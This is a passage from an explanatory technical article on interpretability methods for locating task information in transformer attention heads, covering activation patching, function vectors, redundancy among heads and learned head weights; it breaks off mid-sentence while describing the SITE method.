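# Learning causal weights for attention heads to locate task information in transformers

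## Attention heads and how interventions test them

Learning causal weights for attention heads is a technique in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. It applies to transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer contains hundreds or thousands of small components called attention heads, and only some of them seem to matter for any one task, such as giving the opposite of a word. To find those heads, researchers freeze the model's trained parameters and attach an adjustable number, called a head weight, to each head. They then tune the head weights by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections, each in the direction that lowers an error, until the model does the task. A head whose weight ends up large is a candidate for the place where the model handles the task.

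Learned head weights are called "causal" because learning them involves changing what the heads contribute and observing how the answer changes. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations, finds only correlations. Learning head weights grew out of simpler experiments that alter a single head and measure the result. Most of the technique's vocabulary comes from those experiments, as does the problem it is meant to solve.

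### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. Each layer then adds to these vectors. The current vector at each token position is called the hidden state, or in many papers the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

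Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write one layer's update at the last token as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j=1}^{J} a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ is the contribution of a multilayer perceptron, a block that processes each position separately. The term $a_{\ell j}$ is the contribution of attention head $j$, one of $J$ heads in the layer. The heads move information from one token position to another.

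At each position a head multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values for all positions stacked into $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the head computes

$$\text{head}_{\ell j} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_{\ell j}K_{\ell j}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V_{\ell j}$$

For the last token, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key at every position so far, which gives one score per position. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax function converts them into positive shares that sum to 1, which the head uses to average the values. If one earlier word gets nearly the whole share, the head in effect copies information about that word to the last position.

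The result has fewer than $d$ numbers, so one more learned matrix, the output projection, maps it to the size of the hidden state:

$$a_{\ell j} = \text{head}_{\ell j}\,W^{O}_{\ell j} \in \mathbb{R}^{d}$$

In the original description of the transformer, a layer concatenates the results of its heads and multiplies the combined vector by a single matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same result, written as a sum with one term per head. The vector $a_{\ell j}$ is the head output, which is what one head contributes at one token position before the model adds it to the hidden state.

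Writing the layer as a sum makes experiments easy to set up. An experimenter can delete, scale or replace one head's term without changing the outputs of the other heads in that layer, because they all read the same input. The outputs of later layers do change, because those layers read the altered hidden state, and this is much of the reason these experiments are hard to interpret.

Researchers have many attention heads to choose from. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that they often study, has 144, with 12 in each of its 12 layers. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has 448, and the largest Llama 2 model, from Meta, has 5,120.

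### In-context learning and shuffled examples

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, give this prompt:

> vanish → appear, short → tall, increase →

The model continues with "decrease". This is in-context learning, which means doing a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the model's parameters. The prompt doesn't name the task, so only the relation between the left-hand and right-hand words indicates that the answer should be an opposite rather than a synonym or a French translation.

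A transformer predicts the next token from the hidden state at the final position, but the examples in the prompt are at earlier positions. Only attention moves information between positions, so whatever the model extracts from the examples has to pass through head outputs to affect the prediction. This makes heads a natural place to look for task information.

Todd and colleagues isolate it by shuffling the answers. The prompt above might become "vanish → tall, short → appear, increase →". The words, arrows and length are the same, but no rule now links each word to its partner. The model cannot infer "give the opposite" from ten such pairs, so any difference between runs on the clean and shuffled prompts comes from the correct pairing.

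Shuffling removes the correct pairing between inputs and answers, but it may leave other information about the task. Averaged over six tasks, GPT-J still gave the right answer on 39.1% of shuffled prompts, compared with 5.5% when the prompt held no examples. A list of countries matched with the wrong capitals still narrows the answer to capital cities, and Todd and colleagues acknowledge that a model can guess some tasks from incorrect labels. A head that contributes only something like "the answer is a city" could therefore look unimportant in this comparison, since it would do the same in both runs.

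### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a head means removing its contribution and seeing how the model performs without it. The experimenter replaces the head's output with another value, the simplest being zero. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over some set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on an unrelated input.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation noisy in GPT-2 small. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. Mean ablation keeps this offset and removes only what varies from prompt to prompt, so its effect depends on which prompts are averaged. They studied sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model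 should continue with "Mary". One name occurs twice in every such sentence, so averaging over these sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which the model uses. They therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three different names.

Activation patching resembles ablation but is more selective. The experimenter replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from another run and measures the change in the output. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the internal activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one activation with its saved value. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation is related to the landmark. Repeating this across the model shows which activations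 affect the output.

The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so patching shows no effect for components that process English or recognize that the sentence is about a location. Patching from an Italian version of the same sentence would instead identify components that deal with the language. Ablation can't isolate a single difference this way, because removing a head disrupts everything the head was doing.

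The direction of copying also matters. Suppose one prompt is clean, with the task information in it, and the other is corrupted. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean one is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric, using the example of an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Corrupting either component breaks the answer. Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, because its saved activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". Restoring the head alone does nothing if the word "Peace" is still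 missing. So a component that passes the sufficiency test may be relaying what other components computed.

Patching may also put a model in a state it would never reach by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a clean activation may be incompatible with the corrupted context around it. It recommends combining patching with ablation, tests on prompts not used in the original search, and control patches of unrelated activations.

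### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues used patching to find the heads that carry task information during in-context learning, and most later work on learned head weights starts from their procedure.

It begins with averages. For a task $t$, such as antonyms, they run the model on a set $P_t$ of clean prompts and average each head's output at the last token:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

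They used 100 prompts with ten examples each. Because the query word changes from prompt to prompt, averaging should remove most of the information about any particular word and keep what the prompts share, including the task.

Next they run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ and replace the output of one head with its clean average. All the other heads compute as usual. The causal indirect effect of that head is the gain in the probability of the right answer $y$:

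$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. If the model puts 10% on "decrease" after a shuffled prompt and 16% after the replacement, the effect is 0.06. Averaging over 25 shuffled prompts per task, and then over all tasks, gives the head's average indirect effect, or AIE. For GPT-J there were 18 tasks, so scoring all 448 heads in this way takes about 200,000 patched runs.

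The heads with the highest AIE form a set $\mathcal{A}$. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The set of heads is the same for every task because the AIE averages over tasks. The antonym vector and the French vector differ in the averages that go into the sum. To use a task's vector, the experimenter adds it to the hidden state at the last token of a new prompt, at a single layer, so that $h_\ell$ becomes $h_\ell + v_t$. A layer about a third of the way up the model worked well (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J).

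Todd and colleagues summed 10 heads for GPT-J, because adding more helped little on most tasks. They scaled the number up roughly in line with model size, using 20 heads for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 50 for the 13-billion-parameter version. The table gives their accuracy over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, French translation, past tense and plurals. "No examples" means the prompt contained only the query word.

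| Model | Heads in the sum | Shuffled prompts, without vector | Shuffled prompts, with vector | No examples, without vector | No examples, with vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | 10 of 448 | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 50 of 2,816 | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 100 of 5,120 | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. Dropping that filter changed the results little. The choice of heads matters, since accuracy without examples reached only 9.5% when Todd and colleagues instead added the average hidden state of a whole layer of GPT-J.

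The vectors also work in prompts very different from those that produced them. Given the text 'The word "x", means', with a query word in place of x, GPT-J produced the antonym within five tokens 1.5% of the time. Adding the antonym vector raised this to 55.2%. However, results vary widely between the tasks averaged in the table. Without examples, the vector reached 83.2% for capital cities and 19.7% for the past tense, and it had little effect in GPT-J on some other tasks, including synonyms and sentiment.

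Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector $v$ triggers a computation in the layers above it, and that the heads in $\mathcal{A}$ supply something closer to a label for the task than to the answer. They found that the vector loses nearly all its effect when they add it in the last layers. Antonyms show that it does more than shift a word's representation by a fixed amount, the way some older word vectors shift from "king" towards "queen". If adding $v$ turned "big" into "small", and adding the same $v$ turned "small" into "big", then $2v$ would have to be zero, and $v$ would have no effect. The vector also does more than raise the probability of suitable answer words. Todd and colleagues built a substitute that favours the same top 100 words to almost exactly the same degree, but it scored 4.8% on antonyms, compared with 48.2% for the real vector.

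The heads with high AIE may therefore be where the model passes along which task to perform, while other components in later layers work out the antonym.

Other researchers have since varied the method. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applies it to relations between objects in images and picks a separate set of heads for each relation. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads without patching, by how far their output on task prompts departs from their expected output on general text. This takes much less compute, since it needs one run per prompt and no shuffled prompts. However, a large departure does not show that a head affects the answer, so the ranking still needs to be confirmed by an intervention.

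A single vector may not be able to hold all the information that some tasks require. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, studied a close relative of the function vector, taken from the hidden state at the last arrow without selecting heads. They argue that such a vector behaves like one worked example, blended from the examples in the prompt. One example cannot specify every mapping, and they found the kind of failures this predicts on a series of two-way mappings.

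The average indirect effect (AIE) selects heads by testing each one alone, while every other head still runs on shuffled examples. This selection method is the more pressing issue for identifying which heads matter.

### Why testing heads one at a time can mislead

Suppose a task depends on two heads, and we multiply their outputs by gates $a$ and $b$ respectively. A gate of 1 keeps a head's output, and a gate of 0 removes it. We measure performance by the answer margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer.

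Suppose first that the margin is $4(a + b - ab)$. It is 4 with both heads in place, still 4 with only one, since either can do the whole job, and 0 with neither. An experimenter who ablates the heads one at a time, restoring the first before ablating the second, will see no change either time and conclude that neither matters, even though the model needs at least one of them to answer.

Now let the margin be $4ab$, so that the heads work only together. Removing either one takes the margin from 4 to 0. Each head therefore seems to account for 4 units, for a total of 8, although the full margin is only 4.

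| | Margin $4(a+b-ab)$ | Margin $4ab$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both heads kept | 4 | 4 |
| One head kept | 4 | 0 |
| No head kept | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the two losses from single removals | 0 | 8 |
| Sum of the two gains from single restorations | 8 | 0 |

The last row starts with both heads off and restores one at a time. This reverses the earlier errors, so each redundant head now gets credit for the full 4 units and the cooperating heads get none. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same reversal for circuits that work like an OR gate or an AND gate. The AIE is a restoration test because it puts one clean head output into a run that lacks the task information. Two heads that help only when they work together could therefore both have an AIE of zero, and neither would enter the function vector.

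Wang and colleagues found redundancy of the first kind in a real model before anyone had computed a function vector. They were studying how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, a task called indirect object identification. Over 100,000 sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56 logits. They looked for heads that act directly on the output, using a form of patching that blocks any influence routed through other heads, and found three that notably helped the right answer. At the end of the sentence, these heads attend strongly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to into the output, so Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads.

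Ablating all three heads at once lowered the margin by only 5%, even though the single-head tests had suggested it would ruin the answer.

Other heads had compensated for the ablated ones. When Wang and colleagues repeated the search on the ablated model, heads that had barely affected the output before were now its main contributors. They picked out eight, using a cut-off they call arbitrary, and named them backup name mover heads. Only four of the eight behave much like the heads they replace. Part of the recovery came from heads that lower the right name's score in the intact model. After the ablation they lowered it less, and one of them began to raise it.

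The toy model oversimplifies because its second head does the same thing whether or not the first is present, while a backup head changes its output when the first is removed. An experimenter who looks only at the model's answer cannot tell these cases apart.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup behaviour comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards robustness. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer is missing, another compensates, even in language models trained without dropout.

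Self-repair also occurs when models read ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in several model families. They compared each head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds directly to the logit of the correct next token, with the drop in that logit after ablation. If a head adds 0.5 directly and the logit drops by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads, mostly in later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

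Some of this repair involves no backup head. Just before a transformer computes its logits, it rescales the hidden state to a standard size. Removing a head tends to shrink the hidden state, so the rescaling magnifies what remains, including anything else that supports the right answer. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the repair to this step. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect, the magnification occurred in about 91% of cases with resample ablation and in all cases with zero ablation.

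Heimersheim and Nanda are not very worried about backup heads. They cite an estimate that backups restore about 0.7 of the lost effect, and the remaining 0.3 is usually enough to notice. But the name movers show that backups can mask a group's effect almost completely. Rushing and Nanda also found that the amount restored varies between tokens, so no fixed correction factor will recover the true size of an effect.

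There are too many groups of heads to remedy this by testing every one. GPT-J has 100,128 pairs of heads, so testing each pair on 450 shuffled prompts, as in the calculation of the AIE, would take about 45 million runs. Counting groups of every size, there are about $10^{135}$.

Wang and colleagues had this problem with a far smaller set, the 26 heads in their full account of the task. They first checked that these heads suffice: with everything outside the set ablated, the margin differed from the full model's by 0.46. A smaller set without backup heads came even closer, at 0.1, so this check cannot reveal that backups are missing. They therefore added a stricter criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the whole model to perform alike after any group of heads is removed from both. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so Wang and colleagues sampled.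 Random groups and groups of similar heads revealed no problem. But a greedy search, which added one component at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible, found groups for which circuit and model differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original margin, showing that the circuit had left out something the model could fall back on.

That greedy search already optimises over groups of heads, and learning head weights makes the optimisation continuous. The researcher gives every head a weight that can take values between on and off, runs the frozen model with these weights applied, and computes how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. A single backward pass, the calculation used to train neural networks, computes this for every head at once. The researcher then adjusts all the weights slightly and repeats the process. At each step, the measured effect of a head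 depends on the current weights of the other heads.

In the toy model, this reveals redundant heads. The slope of $4(a + b - ab)$ with respect to $a$ is $4(1 - b)$. When both gates are 1, the slope is zero, so it misses the redundant heads just as single ablation does. When both gates are one half, the slope is 2 for either head. The cooperating pair, whose margin is $4ab$, also has a slope of 2 at that point.

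Joint learning does not determine which of two redundant heads to credit. The margin in the first toy example is 4 whenever either gate is at 1, so it does not favour one solution over another. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) fits a gate to every head of much larger models and reports that these models contain several sets of heads that each suffice for a task.

The function vector has the opposite limitation, because its weights are fixed in advance. It sums average head outputs, giving each selected head a weight of 1 and every other head a weight of 0, based on tests of one head at a time. Saglam and colleagues also used average head outputs, but learned the weights for all heads together by gradient descent. They called the result a Learnable Task Vector.

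## Learning a weighted sum of head outputs

Saglam and colleagues object to the fixed weights of the function vector. They argue that heads probably contribute in different amounts, and that a sum over a few selected heads may miss small contributions from the rest. They hypothesize that a weighted sum of all the heads in a transformer can represent an in-context task, and that gradient descent can find the weights.

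### One vector per layer

The Learnable Task Vector (LTV) is a set of vectors, one for each layer. For task $t$, the vector for layer $\ell$ is

$$v^{\,t}_{\ell} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \omega_{\ell j}\,\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

where $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head $j$ on clean prompts for the task, as in a function vector. The head weight $\omega_{\ell j}$ can be any number, positive or negative. Saglam and colleagues used two models. One is a very small GPT-2 with 9.5 million parameters and 12 layers of 8 heads, which makes 96 weights. The other is GPT-J, whose 28 layers of 16 heads make 448.

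Each layer's vector uses only that layer's heads. Giving every layer its own weights over all the heads in the model would require 12,544 weights for GPT-J, which Saglam and colleagues consider too computationally demanding. They also argue that heads from earlier layers would be redundant, because the hidden state already contains what those heads added, and that heads from later layers would conflict with the order in which a transformer computes. This last argument is weaker, because the averages come from separate prompts and are available before the run begins. A function vector, for example, can include heads from any layer.

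The model adds each layer's vector as it reaches that layer. At the last token, the update from the previous section becomes

$$\tilde h_{\ell} = \tilde h_{\ell-1} + \tilde m_{\ell} + \sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(\tilde a_{\ell j} + \omega_{\ell j}\,\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}\right)$$

The tildes mark values in the altered run, where every layer after the first reads a hidden state that already includes the earlier additions.

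The head's own output $\tilde a_{\ell j}$ stays in the sum whatever the weight is. A weight of 0 leaves the head running as usual, a weight of 1 adds its average task output, and a negative weight subtracts some multiple of that average. These are therefore injection weights, which set how much stored activation enters the model, rather than gates. A weight near 0 suggests that adding the head's average doesn't help, but it does not show that the model could do without the head.

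### Training the weights

The weights can only improve on prompts that the frozen model gets wrong. For language tasks, Saglam and colleagues use shuffled prompts, as Todd and colleagues did, and minimise the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}(\Phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P\left(y_i \mid \tilde p_i;\, v_\Phi^{\,t}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ stands for all the head weights, $\tilde p_i$ is a shuffled prompt, and $P$ is the probability the altered model gives to the right answer $y_i$. An answer with a probability of 10% costs 2.3, and one with 90% costs 0.1. Each training step has four parts:

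1. Run the frozen model on 100 clean prompts with five examples each, and average each head's output.
2. Multiply the averages by the current weights and sum them within each layer.
3. Run the model on a batch of shuffled prompts, adding the layer vectors, and compute the loss.
4. Calculate how the loss would respond to each weight, and adjust the weights slightly. The model's own parameters stay fixed.

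Each step draws a new set of 100 prompts, so the weights cannot overfit to one set of averages. Saglam and colleagues train separate weights for each task, for about 120,000 steps on language tasks. They stop when validation loss has not fallen for 50 steps. They give the batch size as 32 shuffled prompts in the appendix but 256 in the main text.

The weights are called "causal" because the frozen model fails on these prompts and nothing changes except the added vectors, so any gain is due to the weights. That inference is sound for the intervention as a whole, but the gain comes from 448 weights acting together on averages that already carry task information, because they come from clean prompts. It doesn't show whether a head with a large weight also matters when the model reads a clean prompt without the added vectors.

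### Regression on prompts that are too long

The small GPT-2 was trained only on regression, not on text. Each prompt lists pairs of an input $x$ (20 numbers) and its value $f(x)$, then gives a new input whose value the model has to predict. The function $f$ changes from prompt to prompt. Saglam and colleagues tested linear functions $f(x) = w^\top x$, sparse linear functions (most entries of $w$ are zero) and small two-layer neural networks.

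They argue that shuffling would not work here. Training has left the model with a strong assumption that the pairs fit a linear function, and shuffled pairs don't fit one, so shuffling would confuse the model instead of merely withholding the task. They disrupt in-context learning through the length of the prompt. The model has a learned vector for each position, with enough positions for 101 examples in the linear tasks, but in training it saw at most 41. (For the neural networks the limits are 201 and 101.) Beyond the 41st example the position vectors are untrained, and the model's error rises. The LTV weights are then trained to minimise the squared error on these longer prompts:

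$$\min_{\Phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{f,x}\left[\left(\tilde M\left(p^f \mid v_\Phi^{\,f}\right) - f(x_{\text{query}})\right)^2\right]$$

where $\tilde M(p^f \mid v_\Phi^{\,f})$ is the altered model's prediction after reading the prompt $p^f$.

Weights trained on prompts just over the limit made little difference. When trained on prompts with 56 examples for linear functions, or 126 for neural networks, the LTV kept the error close to the model's best even on much longer prompts. Training on still longer prompts did not improve the results significantly. A function vector helped somewhat with linear functions, and Saglam and colleagues improved its results by using 35 heads instead of ten and adding the vector at three layers. In-context vectors, an earlier method that computes a separate vector for each layer from differences in activations, made the predictions worse. When Saglam and colleagues added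 random noise to the example values, the function vector's results got much worse, while the LTV's got only slightly worse.

In the language test, shuffling the list of antonyms removes the rule, whereas here a regression prompt with 80 examples contains more evidence about $f$ than one with 40. The model fails on the longer prompt because it can't handle positions it wasn't trained on. A lower error with the LTV could therefore mean that the LTV supplies the task or that it compensates for the untrained positions. Saglam and colleagues stress that they aren't trying to solve the length problem and use it only to test whether a vector preserves the task. In the abstract of their 2024 workshop version, however, they presented poor performance beyond the trained length as a shortcoming that their method addresses.

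To rule out ordinary fine-tuning as the explanation, Saglam and colleagues compared the LTV with LoRA, a common method that freezes a model's matrices and trains a small correction to each. LoRA had 196,608 trainable parameters, against 96 for the LTV, but after the same 2,000 steps, on prompts of the maximum length, it brought no notable improvement. They conclude that the LTV works by encoding the task.

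The comparison shows that the number of trained parameters can't explain the gain. But the LTV also uses average head outputs, which LoRA doesn't have. If those averages come from other prompts for the same function, they may already contain a summary of $f$, and the weights only have to pass it on. If they pool many functions, they can contain little about any one of them, and the LTV must be acting as a general correction for late positions. The LTV's definition averages over prompts for one task, which suggests separate averages for each function. But the appendix describes the averaging only for language, so the regression result is hard to interpret.

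### Do the hidden states match?

Saglam and colleagues then investigated why the LTV works. They collected final-layer hidden states from 25,600 regression prompts, once from the unaided model at the longest length it was trained on, and once from each method at the maximum length. They compared the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Where the table gives two training lengths for the LTV, the first applies to both kinds of linear function and the second to neural networks.

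| Model at maximum length | Linear | Sparse linear | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided | 1.098 | 1.110 | 0.103 |
| With function vector | 0.646 | 0.572 | 0.223 |
| With LTV, trained on 42 or 102 examples | 0.952 | 0.984 | 0.037 |
| With LTV, trained on 56 or 126 examples | 0.532 | 0.260 | 0.016 |
| With LTV, trained on 86 or 176 examples | 0.344 | 0.199 | 0.013 |
| With LTV, trained on 101 or 201 examples | 0.300 | 0.096 | 0.038 |

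They infer that the LTV works mainly by bringing the last hidden state back in line with that of the model at its best. The table gives this some support, since most of the divergences fall as the training prompts get longer. But divergence tracks performance only loosely. For linear functions, it drops from 0.532 to 0.300 between 56 and 101 examples, while the error barely improves.

The measure also uses only the first principal component, the direction in which a set of hidden states varies most. Saglam and colleagues calculate this direction separately for each set, so two sets could vary along different directions and still get a low score. Similar distributions also don't guarantee similar answers to individual prompts. The claim about hidden states appears in the preprint's abstract but not in the abstract of the version published by the Association for Computational Linguistics in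 July 2025.

### Results on language tasks

For language, they tested GPT-J on 15 tasks with 256 queries per task, both without examples and with five shuffled examples. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was right, and included queries that the model would get wrong even with proper examples. Most figures have a margin of error of about five or six percentage points.

| Task | No examples: unaided | Function vector | LTV | Shuffled examples: unaided | Function vector | LTV |
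| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antonyms | 2.3% | 35.2% | 53.5% | 37.5% | 64.5% | 65.6% |
| English to French | 0.0% | 23.4% | 53.5% | 52.0% | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Product to company | 0.0% | 29.3% | 66.4% | 57.4% | 62.5% | 74.2% |
| Synonyms | 1.2% | 2.7% | 18.8% | 6.2% | 10.5% | 40.6% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.9% | 74.6% | 69.5% | 94.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 10.2% | 23.0% | 41.0% | 18.0% | 20.3% | 21.1% |
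| NER-location | 6.6% | 37.9% | 27.3% | 23.4% | 43.4% | 57.4% |

The LTV had the highest accuracy in 29 of the 30 comparisons, which also included in-context vectors and two methods based on hidden states. The exception was NER-location without examples, where the model picks out the place name in a sentence and the function vector scored more than ten points higher. Saglam and colleagues count 19 of the wins as statistically significant. Their criterion is lenient, because it only requires the LTV's average to lie outside every other method's margin of error. Under a test that allows no overlap between the margins, which is stricter than necessary, 11 wins remain significant.

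The Sentiment results show how much the training prompts matter. Shuffled examples still show that the answer should be "positive" or "negative", so training didn't require the weights to supply that information. Accuracy is 94.5% when the two words appear in the prompt and 10.9% when they don't, far below what guessing between them would achieve. The pattern is reversed on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions with five lettered options. The LTV reaches 41.0% without examples but does no better than chance with shuffled examples, the condition it was trained on. The paper doesn't explain this.

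It is less clear how much of the advantage over function vectors comes from weighting the heads. The LTV also enters at every layer, and Saglam and colleagues attribute the good results of in-context vectors to having a separate vector for each layer. They also train the LTV on correct answers for the same task they test it on, while the function vector uses one set of heads for all tasks. They don't report results for an LTV with every weight fixed at 1, which would have separated these factors. They also don't say whether the test queries appeared in training, though 448 weights leave little room to memorise 2,398 antonym pairs.

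### What the learned weights look like

If the weights show where a task is represented, a few heads or layers should stand out. Saglam and colleagues plotted the weights as heatmaps and found no meaningful pattern, but they suggest that any structure may be too subtle to see. The weights always lay between −3 and 3, although nothing in the training limited or penalised their size.

The initial weights offer a simpler explanation. Each weight starts as a random draw from a standard Gaussian distribution, and 99.7% of such draws lie between −3 and 3, so only about one in 448 should fall outside that range. Untrained weights would therefore give much the same heatmap, and the paper doesn't compare the learned weights with their starting values.

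The weights may not have moved far. Saglam and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. Their appendix gives a rate of 0.00005 for all experiments. At that rate, a weight could move by about 0.1 in total over the 2,000 steps of regression training. The main text implies a higher rate for regression than for language, so the true figure may be larger. Over the 120,000 steps of the language experiments, a weight could move by about 6 at the appendix's rate.

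Even with enough movement, this kind of training doesn't shrink weights that don't matter. If adding a head's average has no effect on the answer, changing its weight doesn't change the loss, so the weight stays at its random starting value. About a third of Gaussian draws are larger than 1 or smaller than −1, so roughly 140 heads in GPT-J would have sizeable weights before any training.

The weights are also ambiguous when heads have similar outputs. Suppose two heads in a layer have the same average output $\bar a$. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 add exactly $\bar a$ to the model, and so do weights of 3 and −2. The loss is the same for both pairs, but a heatmap would show two unremarkable heads for the first pair and two of the strongest heads in the model, with opposite signs, for the second. The weights also don't reflect differences in scale, since a weight of 2 on a head with a small average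 output can add less than a weight of 0.5 on a head with a large one.

Saglam and colleagues do not report three easy checks on the learned weights. Training from several random starts would show which weights are the same each time. Multiplying each weight by the length of its head's average output would put the heads on a common scale. Setting one term of the sum to zero and measuring the loss again would show whether the LTV depends on that head.

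At least for language, their results support the modest form of the hypothesis, which is that some weighted sum of average head outputs carries enough information to restore much of the task. They also make the stronger claim that training approximates the "true" weights the model uses to represent the task. It is unclear what these would be, since a transformer adds every head output with a weight of 1. Nothing in the heatmaps suggests that training has found them.

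### Training the vector itself

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, dispense with the sum over heads. They add a vector $\theta$ to the hidden state at the last token of a prompt without examples, usually at one layer, and adjust the entries of $\theta$ directly by gradient descent to minimise

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

where $x$ is the query and $y$ the right answer. They call the results Learned Task Vectors. They object to one-at-a-time selection of heads for function vectors because it neglects how the heads interact, and training $\theta$ avoids having to select heads at all.

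A Learned Task Vector, $\theta$, has as many adjustable numbers as the hidden state has entries, which is 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, the model used for its main results. An LTV has far less freedom, because in GPT-J each layer's vector must be a weighted sum of 16 average head outputs. The extra freedom of $\theta$ improves performance, but $\theta$ need not resemble anything the model produces, so it doesn't show which heads supply the task information.

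Yang and colleagues instead ask which heads act on the vector after it is added. They trace most of its effect to the heads' value matrices and output projections, which together determine what a head writes when it attends to a position. A small group of "key heads" matters most. These heads are in later layers than the vector and read task information from the hidden state. An LTV's weights concern heads that write task information into the hidden state, so finding one group does not locate the other, even for the same task.

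Averaged over seven tasks, Learned Task Vectors did better than function vectors at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At early layers, the learned vectors matched or exceeded the accuracy the model reached with eight proper examples. They still worked to some extent at late layers, where function vectors largely fail. Yang and colleagues say this contradicts the idea that a model can't use a task vector beyond a certain depth. They found that later layers mostly rotate a vector added early towards directions that favour suitable answers, but mostly change the length of one added late. A late vector has few layers left to act through, so its success doesn't mean the model itself keeps task information at that depth.

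They also offer the method as a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. On film-review sentiment, a single vector at the first layer reached 92.9%, compared with 91.6% for a LoRA correction with twice as many parameters. Saglam and colleagues reject the description of the LTV as fine-tuning, but both methods adjust a few numbers by gradient descent until a frozen model gives the right answers. The main difference is that an LTV has to use average head outputs, and we can learn about individual heads from this only if their weights have a clear meaning. One way to give them a clear meaning is to restrict each weight to between 0 and 1 and use it to set how far a stored task activation replaces the head's own.

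## Learning where to insert stored task activations

Park and Rhee (2025) proposed a method of this kind, called SITE, in *Soft Injection of Task Embeddings Outperforms Prompt-Based In-Context Learning*. The "task embeddings" in the title are stored task activations, one for each attention head. Park and Rhee later revised the work with two more authors as *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested SITE on harder benchmarks and compared it with fine-tuning.

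An earlier method, Multimodal Task Vectors, also overwrites attention heads with stored activations. It picks the heads by repeated random sampling and either overwrites a head completely or leaves it alone. To avoid the sampling, Park and Rhee learn continuous weights for the heads, an idea they took from DARTS, a method for designing neural networks.

### The three stages

SITE first runs the frozen model on 50 clean prompts with ten examples each and averages each head's output at the last token across the prompts. Function vectors are computed from these same averages, $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$.

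The second stage learns the weights, using prompts that contain only a query. At the last token, the model computes each head's output $a_{\ell j}$ as usual, and SITE blends it with the stored one:

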